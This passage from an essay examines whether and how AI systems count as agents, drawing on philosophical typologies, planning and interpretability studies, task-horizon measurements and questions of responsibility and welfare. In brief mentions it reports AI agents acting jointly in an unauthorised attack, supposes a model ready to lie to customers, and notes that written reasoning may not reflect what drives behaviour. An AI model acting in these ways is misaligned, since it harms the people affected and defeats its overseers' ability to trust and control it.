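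An advantage of profiles is that they don't require us to rank every pair of systems. Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, the looped model has more agency than the single answer. The chess program and the single answer may be impossible to rank, if one is better at pursuing a goal and the other has learned more.

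### Agency without intelligence, and the reverse

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks AI has separated agency from intelligence, which used to go together. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes AI as a new kind of agency, in which systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, he says comparing language models to parrots is only partly helpful, mainly because the models combine what they have learned into new texts. But he also recounts that a model gave a foolish answer when he asked it for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter.

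Models now rarely get such questions wrong, but Floridi's claim doesn't depend on their mistakes. He thinks success no longer shows intelligence, so he would presumably say the same of a system that never made a mistake. These systems are intelligent in the modest sense that they adjust their behaviour to their surroundings, and Floridi needn't deny this, because by "intelligence" he means understanding.

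The sociologist Mark Carrigan accepts some of this but disagrees with Floridi about where the agency lies. In *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (2023), he argues that it is spread through a larger system and isn't "in" ChatGPT as a separate thing.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents. They think Floridi's conception is too liberal because it counts any independent output as an action, and they apply three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues had proposed in 2009. They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it, and it isn't the product of its own activity. It fails the normativity condition because its standard of success comes from an error function that trainers chose, and nothing happens to the model if it answers badly. It partly meets the third condition, interactional asymmetry, because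 its own earlier words shape what it does next. Loops and tools strengthen this asymmetry but leave the other two conditions unmet. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an automaton for conversation, a "library-that-talks".

Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model could identify its own errors when asked, but never realised it had made a mistake unless someone prompted it. This observation is out of date, because models trained to reason at length now often stop and correct themselves unprompted. Their main argument still stands, since the standard by which these models correct themselves came from training. But the argument then depends on where a standard must come from, and a person's standards also come partly from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and Almendros would answer that a person is at risk and must act to survive. An AI system that had to earn the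 money for its own computers, and stopped running if it failed, would be at risk in something like this way. It is hard to say whether they should count it as an agent, since a company would still have made the computers.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reach the opposite conclusion from much the same list of conditions. They combine the 2009 conditions with three that Floridi and Jeff Sanders had proposed (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability), and find that systems built on large models meet the combined conditions better than any earlier kind of AI. They reach this conclusion because they count behaviour as normative if goals guide it, even when people set the goals. The two papers largely agree about how the systems work and differ mainly over whether goals set by people are enough.

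### New typologies

Researchers in 2026 mostly tried to sort agents into kinds. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes five minimum requirements for agency, and holds that a system lacking even one isn't an agent, however capable it is. The system must perceive its situation, have commitments, weigh what matters at the moment, observe limits on what it may do, and revise all of these in response to what happens.

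The unusual element is weighing what matters. Dias Ferreira imagines an assistant that simultaneously notices a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a sign that the user hasn't moved for hours. It should probably raise the warning now and leave the rest until later. If one of the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, the order should change. An assistant that reported everything immediately would fail, even though it had perceived the situation correctly. Most current agents never face this problem, because somebody tells them when to start.

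Dias Ferreira then divides agents by whether they act on someone's behalf. A program that learns a game by playing itself is autonomous, a coding agent working for a developer is delegated, and an assistant that stays with its user under a standing permission is "symbiotic". Writers mean different things by "autonomous", so the word alone tells us little about a system. The game-playing program is autonomous for Dias Ferreira because it acts for nobody, and fairly autonomous for Dung because it plays and learns without help. For Barandiaran and Almendros it isn't autonomous at all, because it didn't set its own norms.

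*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) returns to a single essential property, the ability to model the results of one's possible actions. This definition requires foresight in animals and machines alike, and the old chess program easily meets it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines agency more broadly, as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and distinguishes several kinds and levels.

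The table applies the main tests to the three systems. The second row is the causal test of Kenton and colleagues.

| Test | Chess program | Model answering one prompt | Model in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and responds | Yes: its move depends on the position | Yes: its answer depends on the prompt | Yes: it also responds to what its tools return |
| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | Only if someone gives it the new rules | Not unaided: the answer ends before any effect comes back | Often: it can see that a command failed and try another |
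| Learned from the results of its own outputs | No, but programs that learn by playing do | Only if trainers rewarded its answers as well as its predictions | As for the single answer; clearest after training on long tasks |
| Five dimensions | Goal-directed, with little autonomy or efficacy | Weakly goal-directed; waits for a prompt and only writes text | Much more efficacy, some autonomy, and planning if it has learned to plan |
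| Acts successfully, with or without understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintains itself by its own norms | No | No | No, though more of what it does comes from itself |

No test ranks the looped model below the model that gives a single answer. The causal test separates them most sharply, and it would be easy to run. An experimenter could secretly swap what two commands do, so that "copy" moves a file and "move" copies it. A looped model could detect that the original file was gone and switch to the other command, but a model that stops after one answer would have no chance to do so. The information-processing classes of Kagan and colleagues are less helpful, because the system's notes could count either as memory or as a change in its rules.

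*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) offers a related reason why the loop matters. In its model, an agent's history, repertoire of responses and environment always influence its actions and goals. A system with notes from the last three hours has a history to draw on, while a system producing a single answer has almost none.

### Does a language model plan its words?

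A model that produces one word at a time may still look ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used rhyming couplets to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, considers possible rhymes before writing a line or only when it reaches the end. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it" and found activity representing the word "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

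They then altered that activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although this broke the rhyme. So the model used information about a possible last word to choose the words before it. An experiment has to show this kind of use to distinguish using an internal model from merely having one.

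This fits the definition of foresight, though over a very short distance, because the model chose its next few words for where they would lead. It may have learned to do this from predicting text. Poets often pick a rhyme in advance, and guessing that rhyme makes their words easier to predict. Learning to predict planners could therefore teach a system some planning, even though its own predictions had no consequences during training.

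Not every language model plans ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised on the same poetry task. On short programming problems, it planned only sometimes, even when the tasks were similar. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found more planning in larger models of a single family. In one task, a model had to choose between "a" and "an" before naming a profession. The models that planned had already represented a word such as "accountant", which made them write "an". On couplets, even the larger models rarely planned far ahead.

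A model in a loop can also write its plan down, which removes the limit on length, but the written plan may not be what guides its behaviour. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Researchers could test agents the same way, by altering step six of a plan before the agent reaches it and checking whether its behaviour changes.

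### What long tasks measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its current tasks. To complete such tasks, a system must pursue a goal through many steps and recover from many setbacks.

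The length of a task doesn't show how far ahead the system doing it looks. An *E. coli* cell can climb a gradient for an hour with a memory of about four seconds. A software agent could likewise work for a day by repeatedly finding a failing test and fixing the code, without ever predicting more than the next test result.

Agents can also improve on long tasks by making fewer mistakes. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of baking a cake with 98 per cent accuracy and ending up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to a half at about 34 steps. With an accuracy of 0.99, the chance falls to a half at about 69 steps, so the agent can complete tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success, without looking any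 further ahead. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's earlier results quite well. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

A better measure of planning would include choices that look good now and turn out badly later. The business test in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* includes such choices. An order for one product may trigger a delivery fee, leave stock that ages over several days, and use up cash needed for another product the next day. When the researchers optimised decisions for one product at a time, the daily scores rose but the profit over 90 days fell. A high profit is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to delayed effects than a long run of correct daily orders.

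Even then, an agent might have learned good ordering habits in similar businesses. To rule that out, an experimenter could tell it something new that matters only later, such as that the supplier will close for the last week of the month. If the agent orders early without having learned to do so from earlier closures, it has probably combined two facts, as the rats in the sugar-pellet experiment did. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't replace this test, because it doesn't show how an agent uses what it knows.

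### Many copies

Copies of an AI model share every skill and habit, but that similarity does not integrate them into one agent. A thousand copies answering a thousand strangers may all respond to the same question in the same way without anything that happens to one copy affecting the others.

Separate AI agents can coordinate by exchanging messages. In August 2026, METR reported that hundreds of AI agents had acted jointly in an unauthorised attack. Whether such a group is one agent depends on how its members respond when one is disturbed. Suppose twenty copies of a model divide up a large software project, and an experimenter removes the one writing the tests. If the others notice and take over its work, the group is maintaining a goal that doesn't depend on any particular member. If they carry on with their own parts and deliver the project without tests, they are separate agents with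 similar instructions. The experimenter could also give one copy a false belief or a conflicting goal and see whether the others correct it, exclude it or follow it.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues that a group of fairly simple agents can have more agency than its members, because they can gain abilities as a group by interacting with one another and with the environment. It rates a language model's grasp of outcomes as only "association", the level of correlations between prompts and responses. A self-driving car that models the effects of its steering ranks higher. A group of language models can get beyond association if one member acts, another records the result and a third adjusts the plan. It is an open question how much the group adds when each member already does all three.

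A group of copies of the same agent may agree very well and still be poor at noticing its mistakes, because the copies can all make the same ones. Suppose three agents each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and settle disagreements by majority vote. The vote is right about 90 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80 per cent of the time if they always make the same mistakes, however many copies vote.

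A worker bee and her colony can both be agents, and so can a copy of an AI system and its team. List and Pettit's court example shows that a group's conclusion can differ from the one most of its members would reach. A group of copies could also disband after finishing a task, and its members could join other groups with other aims, so a count of agents might be correct only briefly.

### Where is the agent?

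In a rat or a slime mould, it is easy to identify the system being tested for agency, but with AI there are at least four candidates. Barandiaran and Almendros remark that even for ChatGPT it is hard to say what is being assessed, because the operations, the text passing through them and the hardware that runs them can all be described separately.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. They determine most of the model's skills and habits, but they do nothing while stored on a disk. A model with the same weights can help a tenant in one conversation and her landlord in another, so the weights don't contain either person's goal.

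A running instance is the weights being run on one conversation or task. It has a particular goal and history, and is probably the candidate most people have in mind. Its boundaries are unclear, because a provider may move a conversation between machines from one message to the next. On a long task, the software may also close an instance when its text grows too long and start a new one with only a summary of what happened.

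A third candidate is the character, such as the patient, slightly formal assistant that a user seems to be talking to. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) shows why we should be careful with this candidate. Suppose a model plays twenty questions and claims to have thought of an object. If the user gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, and all of them may fit the earlier answers. The character claimed to have an object in mind, but the system may never have settled on one. A character can still be stable in the ways that matter for prediction, and a company can even give new weights the same name and much the same manner.

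The last candidate is the whole system, which consists of the model, instructions, notes, tools and the software that runs the loop. We can compare it with the other candidates by changing one part at a time. If engineers switch to a newer model halfway through the software repair and leave everything else in place, the work will probably continue, perhaps in a different style. Deleting the instructions and notes stops the work, even if the model stays the same. The goal of the repair therefore belongs to the whole system more than to the weights. The model's readiness to lie to a customer, however, might survive the loss of its notes and reappear in an unrelated task, which would suggest that it comes from the weights.

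This is an example of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe, and the right frame depends on the question. Someone who wants to predict whether the software repair will succeed should look at the whole system. A regulator who wants to know whether ten products share a fault should look at the weights.

### What follows from calling it an agent

If a system is an agent, we should expect it to find another way to its goal when something blocks it, even if it understands nothing, feels nothing and all its goals come from elsewhere. Anyone who secures a computer against a model running in a loop therefore has to consider the goal the model is pursuing, as well as the commands it usually runs.

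Classifying an AI system as an agent doesn't settle who should answer for the damage it causes. A dog is an agent by nearly every test, yet when it bites a visitor, the owner pays. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada treats whether a reinforcement-learning agent could be morally responsible as a separate question, where being responsible means that it would be appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent.

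Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency for a similar reason. A corporation can sign contracts and be sued in its own name, whether or not it has a conscience, while a newborn child has legal rights but can't make a contract. Fourie sorts agents as legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He classes an individual non-human legal agent as controversial but thinks the law may need the category, because it can be hard to attribute an AI system's action to a particular person when nobody told the system to take it. Such a category also risks letting a company blame its product.

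Dias Ferreira holds that the person who gives an agent permission to act is responsible for it while it acts under that permission, and that its owner is responsible when nobody has given permission. He also distinguishes the power to withdraw permission from the power to switch the agent off, since a customer may have the first and a supplier the second.

A separate question is whether an AI system could be wronged. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that it might be, even if it has no feelings. The moral premise is that "robust agency" is enough for a being's interests to matter for their own sake. Robust agency takes much more than sensing and responding, because it involves setting and pursuing goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps also reflecting on them. The factual premise is that certain kinds of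 planning, reasoning and choosing between actions are enough for robust agency, and that AI systems may soon have them. Long, Sebo and colleagues don't claim to have proved either premise, but they think there is a realistic chance that both are true, and that this is enough to oblige companies to prepare.

The main objection is that nothing can be good or bad *for* a being that feels nothing. When a chess program loses, it fails to reach its goal but feels no disappointment. Better planning and beliefs about its own goals would make the program a more sophisticated agent, but according to the objection, it still couldn't be harmed.

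A defender of the argument can reply that people have interests that don't depend on their feelings. Someone whose friends mock her behind her back has lost something she cared about, even if she never finds out. But she can also feel, and perhaps her friends' contempt matters only because she would be hurt to learn of it. Our clearest examples of beings with desires are all beings we also take to have feelings, so we can't easily tell from our intuitions about them whether their interests come from their desires or their feelings.

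Someone who accepts the moral premise still has to decide what counts as a desire. An employee can carry out an instruction skillfully without caring whether the work succeeds. Similarly, a model run in a loop that is given the instruction "fix the fault" in a file and works on it all night may pass almost every test for agency in the table without wanting the fault fixed.
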